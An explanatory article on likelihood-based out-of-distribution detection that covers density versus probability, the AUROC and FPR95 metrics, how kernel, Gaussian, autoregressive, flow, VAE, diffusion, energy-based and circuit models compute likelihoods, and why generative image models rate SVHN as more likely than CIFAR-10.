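# Density and likelihood scores for out-of-distribution detection

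## What does an out-of-distribution monitor measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine-learning system that do not come from the distribution behind its training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID). The task exists because most trained models cannot decline an input. An image classifier with ten classes computes ten numbers for every image and converts them with the softmax function into ten probabilities that sum to one. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that has no bird class but receives a photograph of a bird. The classifier still assigns all of the probability to its existing classes.

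When an input fits none of its classes, a classifier often still gives some classes much higher probability than others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top digit received an average probability of 91%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace such errors to the training task. A network that learns to separate cats from dogs needs only the features that differ between them. If an airplane has one of those features, the network may label it a cat with high confidence.

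An out-of-distribution monitor runs beside the classifier and checks each input x by computing a score S(x) and comparing it with a threshold λ. Under the convention in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, a higher score means a more foreign input, and the monitor raises an alarm when S(x) ≥ λ. Engineers decide what happens after an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions human intervention and a switch to a safe fallback. A higher λ tends to reduce false alarms but let more foreign inputs through. A missed input may let a hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, teach operators to ignore the alerts.

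The score measures how well an input fits the training data, not whether the classifier will get it right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate these questions in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection for aircraft. One type of monitor in their scheme checks the declared operating conditions, such as weather or time of day. An OOD monitor checks the input against the training data. A "model scope" monitor tries to predict the errors of one particular model. The last two can disagree, because a model may handle some OOD inputs correctly and fail on some in-distribution ones. An OOD input may also be harmless, and Lin and Dutta (2025) give this as their reason for predicting collisions directly in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*.

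### Density, probability and likelihood

The most direct way to score how well a new input fits the training data is to build a statistical model of that data and compute the model's probability density at the input. Density is probability per unit of volume (or per unit of length, if the data are single numbers), and it is easy to mistake for probability.

Suppose that the training data are the heights of adults, and that they follow a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 1.70 metres and a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. The density at height x is

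p(x) = 1 / (0.10 × √(2π)) × exp(−(x − 1.70)² / (2 × 0.10²)).

The density at the mean height is 3.99 per metre. This cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. To get a probability, one must integrate the density over an interval. The probability of a height between 1.65 and 1.75 metres is 0.38, close to the density at the mean times the interval's width, 3.99 × 0.10. The probability of a height of exactly 1.70 metres is zero. Recording the same people's heights in centimetres lowers the density at the mean to 0.0399 per centimetre, but 38% of them still fall in the same interval.

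A change of units multiplies every density by the same factor, so it doesn't alter which inputs have the higher density, but other changes of coordinates can. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) plots a case in which a simple order-preserving transformation reverses the density ranking of two points. The same reversal occurs for a quantity whose natural logarithm follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the original scale, the values 0.5 and 1 have densities of 0.63 and 0.40. On the logarithmic scale, the same two values have densities of 0.31 and 0.40. The same choice of scale arises in image monitoring, since pixel brightness can be stored on more than one scale.

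In OOD detection, the likelihood of an input is the density that a fitted model assigns to it, although statisticians usually speak of the likelihood of a model's parameters given some data. Almost everyone works with the logarithm of this density, mostly because the density itself can be too small for a computer to represent. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a model may compute its density as a product of 3,072 factors. If a typical factor is 0.1, the product is 10 to the power −3,072, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent (about 10 to the power −324). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, here about −7,074, which a computer can store easily. It also preserves order, so any threshold on the density has an exact counterpart on the log-likelihood. The corresponding foreignness score is −log p(x), which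 rises as the density falls.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

When people call an input plausible, likely or typical under a model, they may mean any of three different quantities. The example of a person 1.90 metres tall shows how much these can differ.

The density at 1.90 metres is 0.54 per metre, well below the peak of 3.99. That value alone is not enough to decide whether to raise an alarm, because it depends on the unit of length and has no built-in threshold for what is too low.

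A density ratio divides the density under the training distribution by the density under a reference distribution, which describes a stated alternative source of the input. If the alternative is basketball players, with a mean of 2.00 metres and the same spread of 0.10, the ratio at 1.90 metres is 0.22, so that height is about 4.5 times as dense among the players as among the training population. If the alternative is children, with a mean of 1.20 metres and the same spread, the ratio is about six billion. The person's height and its density under the training distribution are the same in both comparisons. The ratio also has the advantage of not depending on the coordinates, because stretching the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Its disadvantage is that someone has to choose the reference. Even Christopher Bishop's 1994 proposal to flag low-density inputs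 relies on such a choice, because it gives the right decision when novel inputs are spread uniformly over the input space, as Järve and colleagues recount.

The remaining quantity is the input's rank among the training scores, meaning the share of training inputs whose density is as low or lower. In the example, these are the people at least 1.90 metres tall and those at most 1.50 metres tall, together 4.6% of the population. Statisticians call such a share a p-value. It lies between 0 and 1, which makes a threshold easy to interpret. An alarm at p-values below 0.01 should go off for about one ID input in a hundred. With flexible models, it is safer to rank the input among ID inputs that the model was not fitted to, because a model can assign its own training examples unusually high densities. Ranking does not change the order of the densities, so if a model gives foreign images a higher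 density than images like those it was trained on, the foreign images will also get higher p-values. A rank does, however, allow an alarm for suspiciously high densities as well as low ones.

Much of the disagreement over likelihood scores comes from confusing these quantities. An input with a high density can still be far more typical of another source, or have a density that few training inputs come close to.

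### Which inputs count as foreign

Researchers distinguish two main kinds of change in data. In semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a classifier that has no bicycle class receives an image of a bicycle. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a camera system trained on daytime images runs at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation of labels to inputs, p(y|x), stays fixed. It defines semantic shift as the appearance of new labels that do not overlap with the training labels.

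Taken literally, "out of distribution" covers both kinds, but most benchmarks count only the semantic kind. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because a dog classifier ought to recognise it anyway. This convention is awkward for density scores, because a density model of images has no access to the labels and responds to any change in the pixels. It may correctly flag the blurry dog as unusual, and the benchmark will count the alarm as an error. Whether it is an error depends on what the alarm is for. If the classifier performs badly on blurred images, the operator may want the alarm.

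Benchmarks also separate near OOD from far OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also differing in general appearance. Zhang and colleagues apply this division to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. Their near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and their far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes leave few objects that are obviously remote, they sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so the gap between near and far results is partly a product of the sorting.

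It is harder to separate an OOD input from a rare ID input. Every distribution with tails produces unusual members, and as Li and colleagues point out, an input from a low-density region of the training distribution does not by itself show that the distribution has changed. Hodge and colleagues give two examples involving traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for the European market. A rare European sign is within that domain, but the network may never have learned it if it occurs in only a few training images. They class the rare sign as OOD with respect to the model, although it is ID by origin. A density monitor may well flag both signs, and an engineer cannot tell from the score alone which of the two situations has occurred.

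The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* avoids this ambiguity by excluding the cases where it arises. It counts a distribution as OOD if one can find regions that contain as much of its probability as one likes and arbitrarily little of the ID distribution's. Under a strict reading, overlapping bell curves never satisfy this. The basketball players are not OOD relative to adults in general, because every interval of heights has some probability in both groups. No score can settle which group a height of 1.90 metres came from; it can only indicate which group is more likely.

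### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Since some overlap is the normal case, researchers judge a score by how well it separates a set of ID inputs from a set of OOD inputs. The two usual measures are easiest to follow on a small made-up example, in which higher scores mean more foreign inputs:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| Five OOD inputs | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs that the monitor flags against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, across all thresholds. The area equals the chance that a random OOD input has a higher score than a random ID input. The example has 25 pairs of one OOD input and one ID input. The OOD score of 4 is higher than three ID scores, 6 and 7 are each higher than four, and 9 and 10 are each higher than all five. The OOD score is therefore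 higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score separates the groups but tends to be higher for ID inputs.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is measured at a single threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it as the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 8. The monitor then also accepts the OOD inputs that score 4, 6 and 7, for an FPR95 of 60%. The same ten scores therefore give a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95, because one unusual ID input scores 8. The two measures can also change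 by very different amounts. When Liang and colleagues replaced plain classifier confidence with a modified version, AUROC in one CIFAR-10 test rose from 95.3% to 99.1%, while FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Definitions of FPR95 vary. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of OOD inputs, then reports the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake. In the example, that threshold is 4, so the monitor flags the ID scores 5 and 8, and FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC, by contrast, stays the same whichever group is labeled positive, as long as the sign of the score is also reversed.

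Because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, it can be high even when the raw scores look unreasonable. In the digit experiment, where noise received an average top probability of 91%, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% because most real digits received even higher probabilities. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the monitor accepts 95% of ID inputs, it will raise about fifty false alarms and at most one true alarm per thousand inputs.

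## How is the likelihood of an input computed?

A density model is a formula with parameters that training adjusts to give the training data high density. The likelihood of a new input is the formula's value at that input. Some models compute this value in a single pass through a neural network. Others contain an integral with no known solution, so the software has to bound or approximate it.

| Model | Source of the density | Result | Cost of scoring one input |
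|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimate | A small bump around each training example | Exact | One distance per training example |
| Gaussian or Gaussian mixture | One or several bell curves | Exact | One matrix product per curve |
| Autoregressive model | A prediction of each value from the earlier ones | Exact | Usually one network pass |
| Normalizing flow | An invertible map to a simple distribution | Exact in most designs | One network pass |
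| Variational autoencoder | Hidden variables behind each input | Lower bound | One pass per random sample |
| Diffusion or flow-matching model | Gradual conversion of noise into data | Lower bound or numerical approximation | Tens to about 1,000 passes |
| Energy-based model | An unrestricted network output | Unnormalised | One network pass |
| Probabilistic circuit | Nested sums and products of simple distributions | Exact | One pass through the circuit |

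An "exact" likelihood is the fitted model's density computed without approximation. The model may still describe the data badly, and even an exact likelihood can be higher for out-of-distribution images than for familiar ones. Likelihoods from different model families are also on different scales, so each model needs its own threshold. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of density model to medical records and data from simulated robots. The likelihoods varied so much between families that a penalty based on them was hard to set.

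### Kernel estimates, Gaussians and mixtures

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on each of the N training examples x₁, …, x_N. The density at a new input is the average height of the bumps there:

p(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ).

K_h is the bump, and the bandwidth h is its width. Suppose the training values are 1, 2 and 6, and h is 1. At x = 2, the three bumps have heights of 0.242, 0.399 and 0.0001, which average to 0.214. At x = 4, in the gap between 2 and 6, the average is 0.037. A much smaller bandwidth would leave a separate spike on each example, and a much larger one would smooth over the gap. Computing a score takes longer as the training set grows, because it requires the distance to every example. Tumay and colleagues save time by approximating the sum with only the nearest neighbours' bumps.

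A single Gaussian replaces all of these bumps with one bell curve. For an input of d numbers, its log-density is

log p(x) = −½ × [d log 2π + log det Σ + (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The determinant, det Σ, measures the volume the data occupy. The last term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. Software inverts Σ once, and each score then takes about d² multiplications, or 9.4 million for a 32 × 32 colour image.

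A single Gaussian fits clustered data badly. If half of the data lie around 0 and half around 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, the best single Gaussian has its peak density of 0.126 at 3, where there are almost no data. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussians, p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), with weights πₖ that sum to one. With two components, its density is 0.004 at 3 and 0.199 at 0. This density is still exact, and computing it takes one Gaussian evaluation per component.

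### Why kernel estimates break down in high dimensions

A kernel estimate relies on training examples close to the input, and in hundreds of dimensions there are hardly any. If data are spread evenly along a line of length 1, an interval of length 0.01 holds 1% of them. If they are spread evenly through a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them needs sides of length 0.955, so it covers almost the full range of every coordinate and is no longer local.

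The same thing happens with 50,000 Gaussian training examples, each consisting of 500 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new input from the same distribution lies about 32 units from a typical training example and about 28 from the nearest one. With a bandwidth of 1, the nearest example's bump has fallen to around 10⁻¹⁷⁰ times its peak height at that distance, and the bumps of slightly more distant examples are much lower still. One or a few of the 50,000 examples therefore determine almost all of the average. A bandwidth of around 10 would let many examples contribute, but that is ten times the spread of the data along each coordinate, so the estimate would blur nearly all of the structure.

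More data does not help much in high dimensions. With N examples in d dimensions, the average squared error of a kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4 + d)) for smooth densities and the best choice of bandwidth. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 67 million times as much in 100 dimensions. Kernel estimates remain reasonable when each input is a handful of sensor readings. For sparse, high-dimensional data, Tumay and colleagues argue for neural density models, which can learn structure that many examples share instead of relying on close neighbours.

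### Autoregressive models

Any joint probability can be split into a chain of predictions, each conditional on what came before:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

An autoregressive model is a network trained to predict each value in an input from the values before it. In text, the values are tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01 and a log-likelihood of −4.6. In images, the network predicts the colour values pixel by pixel in a fixed order, usually row by row. Each prediction is a proper probability distribution, so their product is also a proper distribution and the likelihood is exact.

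Generating an image this way is slow, since the network must generate each value before it can predict the next. Scoring is faster because the whole input is already known, so a network that masks the later values from each prediction can compute all the predictions in one pass.

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) treats each colour value as one of 256 categories and predicts it with a softmax, which worked better than a continuous distribution in its experiments. However, a softmax does not encode that brightness 100 is close to 101, and if a value never occurs in training, the network learns to give it a probability near zero. One such value in a test image could then drastically lower the likelihood of the whole image. *PixelCNN++* (2017) instead fits a mixture of about five smooth curves to each colour value. The probability of a whole number is the area under the mixture from half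 a step below it to half a step above. The two end values, 0 and 255, also receive the probability that falls beyond their ends of the scale. This suits real photographs, in which 255 is far more common than its neighbours.

### Bits per dimension and noisy pixels

Log-likelihoods of images run to thousands, so researchers usually report them as bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (d × log 2).

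The small colour image from the earlier example, with 3,072 values and a log-likelihood of −7,074, scores 3.32 bits per dimension. An ideal compression scheme based on the model would need that many bits per colour value to store the image. A lower score means a higher likelihood. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible colour values scores 8.

Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to very large differences in density. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) reports 3.35 on CIFAR-10 for Glow, a normalizing flow, and 2.99 for its best diffusion model. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 0.36 amounts to about 1,100 bits per image, or a typical density ratio of 10 to the power 333.

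Most of the remaining model families describe continuous values, while stored pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Fitting a continuous density directly to whole numbers can produce a degenerate solution, because a model can raise the likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. With 256 equal spikes of standard deviation 0.001, the density at each whole number is 1.56, compared with 0.0039 for an even spread. Spikes a thousand times narrower raise it to about 1,560. A model could therefore reach a very high likelihood after learning only that pixel values are whole numbers.

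To prevent this, researchers add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value, a step called dequantization. A stored value of 17 can then appear anywhere between 17 and 18, and a narrow spike misses most of that interval. The noise also connects the density to a real probability. Let P(x) be the total probability that the continuous model gives to the small cube of noisy versions of image x. Then

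average over the noise u of log p(x + u) ≤ log P(x),

because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Even an exact density model therefore gives only a lower bound for the image as stored, and its score changes slightly with each draw of noise. Comparisons also require a common brightness scale. Recording pixels from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 256, without correcting for it, lowers the result by 8 bits per dimension.

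### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow passes the input x through an invertible function f to obtain z = f(x), and training shapes f so that the transformed data follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x is the density of z, corrected for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The Jacobian matrix ∂f/∂x contains the rate at which each output changes with each input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales small volumes.

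Consider a flow with one layer and one input, z = (x − 3)/2, and a standard normal distribution for z. To score x = 5:

- The flow gives z = (5 − 3)/2 = 1.
- The standard normal log-density at 1 is −½ log 2π − ½ × 1² = −0.919 − 0.5 = −1.419.
- The function halves every length, so the correction is log ½ = −0.693.
- The sum is log p(5) = −0.919 − 0.5 − 0.693 = −2.112, a density of 0.121.

If z is standard normal, then x = 2z + 3 is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and its log-density at 5 is −2.112. Without the −log 2 correction for the scaling, the score would be −1.419, and the density would integrate to 2 instead of 1.

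Practical flows stack many layers and add up their corrections. Computing each layer's Jacobian determinant is slow because the standard method takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 29 billion for a small colour image. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes the usual solution, the coupling layer, which leaves some values unchanged and feeds them to a network whose outputs rescale and shift the rest. The Jacobian of such a layer is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the scale factors. The layer is also easy to invert, because the scales and shifts can be recomputed from the unchanged values.

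This allows an exact density to be computed in one network pass. Some designs are more flexible but less exact. Kim and Yoon mention invertible residual networks, whose early version produced biased log-densities that later work set out to correct.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a few hidden variables z lie behind each input. One network, the decoder, describes the inputs that a given z could produce. The density of x is an average over all possible hidden values, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, and this integral is usually intractable. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z | x) of hidden values that could plausibly have produced x. With its help one can compute a lower bound:

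log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the decoder can reproduce x from the hidden values. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's proposed distribution departs from the general distribution of hidden values.

The gap between the bound and the true log-density can be calculated exactly for a simple model. Let z be standard normal, and let x equal z plus independent standard normal noise. Then x is Gaussian with variance 2, and the true log-density at x = 2 is −2.266. The correct distribution of z given this x has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Suppose the encoder outputs the correct mean but a variance of 1. The first term of the bound is then −1.919 and the second subtracts 0.5, which gives −2.419. The gap of 0.153 is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the correct one.

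Drawing several hidden values tightens the bound. The importance-weighted estimate, which Tumay and colleagues use when scoring, draws K values from the encoder and computes

log [(1/K) × Σₖ p(x | zₖ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x)].

On average, this estimate equals the ordinary bound when K = 1 and rises towards the true log-density as K grows. It takes one encoder pass and K decoder passes, and it varies with the random draws. The gap between the estimate and the true log-density may differ from input to input. An encoder trained only on ID data may make poor proposals for OOD inputs, so a low score can result from poor proposals as well as low density.

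### Diffusion and flow-matching models

A diffusion model is trained on data with increasing amounts of added noise and learns to undo the noise step by step. Its steps act like a long chain of hidden variables, so it has a variational bound similar to the VAE's. For noisy versions x₁, …, x_K of an input x,

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | x₁)] − Σₖ E[KL(q(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ, x) ‖ p(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ))] − KL(q(x_K | x) ‖ p(x_K)),

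where k in the sum runs from 2 to K. Each term in the sum compares the correct way to remove a little noise, given the original input, with the network's attempt to do so without it. The last term checks that the final version is close to pure noise. With about 1,000 steps, one score takes about 1,000 network passes. Tumay and colleagues compute only 20 to 50 of the terms and argue that this is accurate enough to separate ID from OOD inputs. On their simulated robots, however, the diffusion model separated them worst of the five families, though the shortcut may not be the cause.

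Another route treats the model as a continuous flow. Every diffusion process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow equation, which moves points smoothly between data and noise and produces the same distribution at every noise level. Flow-matching models learn such a motion directly. If v(x, t) is the velocity of a point at time t, with noise at time 0 and data at time 1, then

log p(x) = log p_noise(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(x_t, t) dt.

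Software traces the input x back to its starting point x₀ in the noise and evaluates the Gaussian log-density there. It also integrates the divergence, div v, which measures how quickly the motion expands volumes, along the path and subtracts the result. This integral replaces the log-determinant in an ordinary flow. In the example above, a motion that steadily doubles all lengths between time 0 and time 1 has a constant divergence of 0.693, so the correction is the same as before.

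The divergence is the trace of v's Jacobian J, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Computing it exactly takes a backward pass for each of the d coordinates at every step. *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) describes this computation as order d² and, like most work in this area, uses a random estimate instead. The estimate is εᵀJε, where ε is a random vector whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) has trace 4. If each entry of ε is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate is 6 when the two entries have the same sign and 2 when they have opposite signs, which averages to 4. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but any single draw is noisy. Each draw takes about as much computation as one more evaluation of the network, whatever the value of d.

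The result, which papers often call an exact likelihood, is exact only up to a desired accuracy, as Järve and colleagues point out. It depends on the random vectors, the equation solver and its tolerance, and the point where the integration stops. The integration stops before zero noise because the equations become unstable there. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* stops it at time 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports that smaller cut-offs generally gave better likelihoods.

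The bound and the flow calculation estimate different densities. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that one trained network defines two distributions, one through the random denoising process and one through the deterministic equation. The two are identical if the network has learned its task perfectly, but can differ if it hasn't. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) warns that, with an imperfect network, the usual training objective gives no guarantee about the deterministic version. This makes a well-known result harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, an early diffusion model had a bound of 3.70 bits per dimension or more, while the flow calculation gave 3.28. Some of that gap comes from the bound being loose, but some may come from the difference in density. The bound was also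 computed on whole-number pixels, and the flow calculation on noisy ones.

Accurate integration typically takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, according to *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025). If one evaluation took 10 milliseconds, 1,000 would take 10 seconds, far too long to check every frame from a camera. Taking fewer steps makes the result inaccurate. The paper's flow-matching model scored 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 steps and −9.93 with 8. A negative average is impossible for images with whole-number pixels, because it would require probabilities above 1.

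Ai and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the accumulated divergence over a large stretch of time, so that it can skip the small steps. Their best variant recovers 3.12 with 8 steps but gives only 1.62 with one. These are averages over a test set, so they do not show whether individual images keep their order, which a monitor depends on. Järve and colleagues reduce the computation differently, by modelling a classifier's learned features, which are far fewer than the pixels.

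### Energy-based models

All of the models so far are built so that their total probability is one. An energy-based model drops this restriction. A network computes a single number E(x), the energy, and the density is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Any network with a single output can serve as the energy function E(x), but the normalising constant Z is an integral over every possible input. For a small colour image, a grid with only ten points per coordinate would need 10 to the power 3,072 evaluations. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) note in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that for most energy functions one cannot even estimate Z reliably. In practice, one can compute only the unnormalised log-density, −E(x), which takes one network pass.

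An unnormalized density is enough for a monitor that uses a single model. The normalizing constant Z is the same for every input, so leaving it out shifts all log-densities equally and doesn't change their order. For example, an input with energy 2 is e³ (about 20) times as dense as one with energy 5, regardless of Z. Without Z, however, we can't compute bits per dimension or tell which of two separately trained models gives an input the higher density. The log of the ratio between the two models' densities is off by an unknown constant, although setting the threshold on in-distribution data compensates for this.

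The missing normalizing constant causes more trouble in training. Each update lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. Drawing those samples requires a long random search for low-energy inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues shorten the search, which biases the sampler. The energy can therefore be unreliable in regions the sampler rarely visits, and out-of-distribution inputs may fall in those regions.

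### Probabilistic circuits

Probabilistic circuits restrict the model so that the likelihood is easy to calculate exactly. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) describes them as networks of three kinds of node. Input nodes hold simple distributions of one variable each, product nodes multiply their children's outputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages of theirs. The children of a product node must cover separate variables, and the children of a sum node must all cover the same ones. Under these rules, every node represents a valid distribution, and the top node gives the likelihood of the whole input.

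Take two yes-or-no variables, A and B, and a sum node with weights 0.6 and 0.4 over two product nodes. Under the first product node, A is "yes" with probability 0.9 and B with 0.2. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. The likelihood of A = yes and B = no is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.444.

A Gaussian mixture with uncorrelated coordinates is a circuit of the same shape, with bell curves at the input nodes. Deeper circuits share parts between many such combinations. Evaluating a circuit requires visiting each node once, so computation time grows in proportion to the circuit's size. Missing values are also easy to handle. If a sensor fails to report B, replacing B's input nodes with 1 gives the exact probability of A = yes, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The restrictions make complicated data such as photographs harder to model. Bhumika K and colleagues test their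 method on tables and handwritten digits.

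## Why do image models rate some foreign images as more likely than their own?

A monitor that flags low likelihoods works only if foreign images get lower likelihoods than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that foreign images often get higher likelihoods. They trained a small version of the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, and used it to score test images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and used it to score test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

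| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension (lower = more likely) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

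The CIFAR-10 model scored images of house numbers (SVHN) 1.075 bits per dimension better than new CIFAR-10 images. Over 3,072 colour values, this amounts to about 3,300 bits, so the model typically gave a house-number image a density about 10^994 times that of a new CIFAR-10 image. The histograms show the whole of SVHN shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images can't explain the gap.

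The same thing happened with other datasets and models. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the portraits. A Glow trained on ImageNet assigned slightly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, and much higher ones to SVHN. An autoregressive model and a VAE both failed on the two pairs in the table. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

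The failure has a direction, however. A Glow trained on SVHN does not rate CIFAR-10 above SVHN. Kim and Yoon measured both directions for five pairs with a residual flow, a later version of the invertible residual networks mentioned above. The AUROC values below use low likelihood as the sign of a foreign image:

| Pair (A / B) | Trained on A, B foreign | Trained on B, A foreign |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.997 |
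| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.995 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.582 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.979 |

Every model trained on more varied images rates house numbers as more likely than its own kind of image, while a model trained on house numbers almost never makes this error. The last row is surprising because this flow succeeds on the clothing and digit images where Glow failed. Kim and Yoon enlarged those images and copied the grey channel three times, so the type of flow may not be the only reason for the difference.

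### Foreign images with less contrast

When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood, SVHN scored slightly worse than CIFAR-10 on the density of the transformed image and much better on the correction for stretching. To test whether the correction explained SVHN's higher likelihood, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values without rescaling them, which makes the correction the same for every image. This version still gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

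The constant correction makes this version simple enough to analyse. Suppose that the two datasets have the same average image, and approximate the log-density around that average by a quadratic curve. The difference between the datasets' average log-likelihoods is then about

½ × Σᵢ cᵢ × (variance of value i in the foreign data − variance of value i in the training data),

where cᵢ is the curvature of the log-density in direction i. A Gaussian log-density curves downwards, so cᵢ is negative and the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Putting these into the formula gives SVHN an advantage of

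(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution the flow maps its data to. Squares are never negative, so this approximation gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. That would explain why neither longer training nor an ensemble made a difference. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller spread.

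ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets and SVHN the smallest, and their likelihoods under the ImageNet model fall in the order the account predicts. The account also predicts that moving all the pixels of an image towards mid-grey will raise its likelihood, which happened for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

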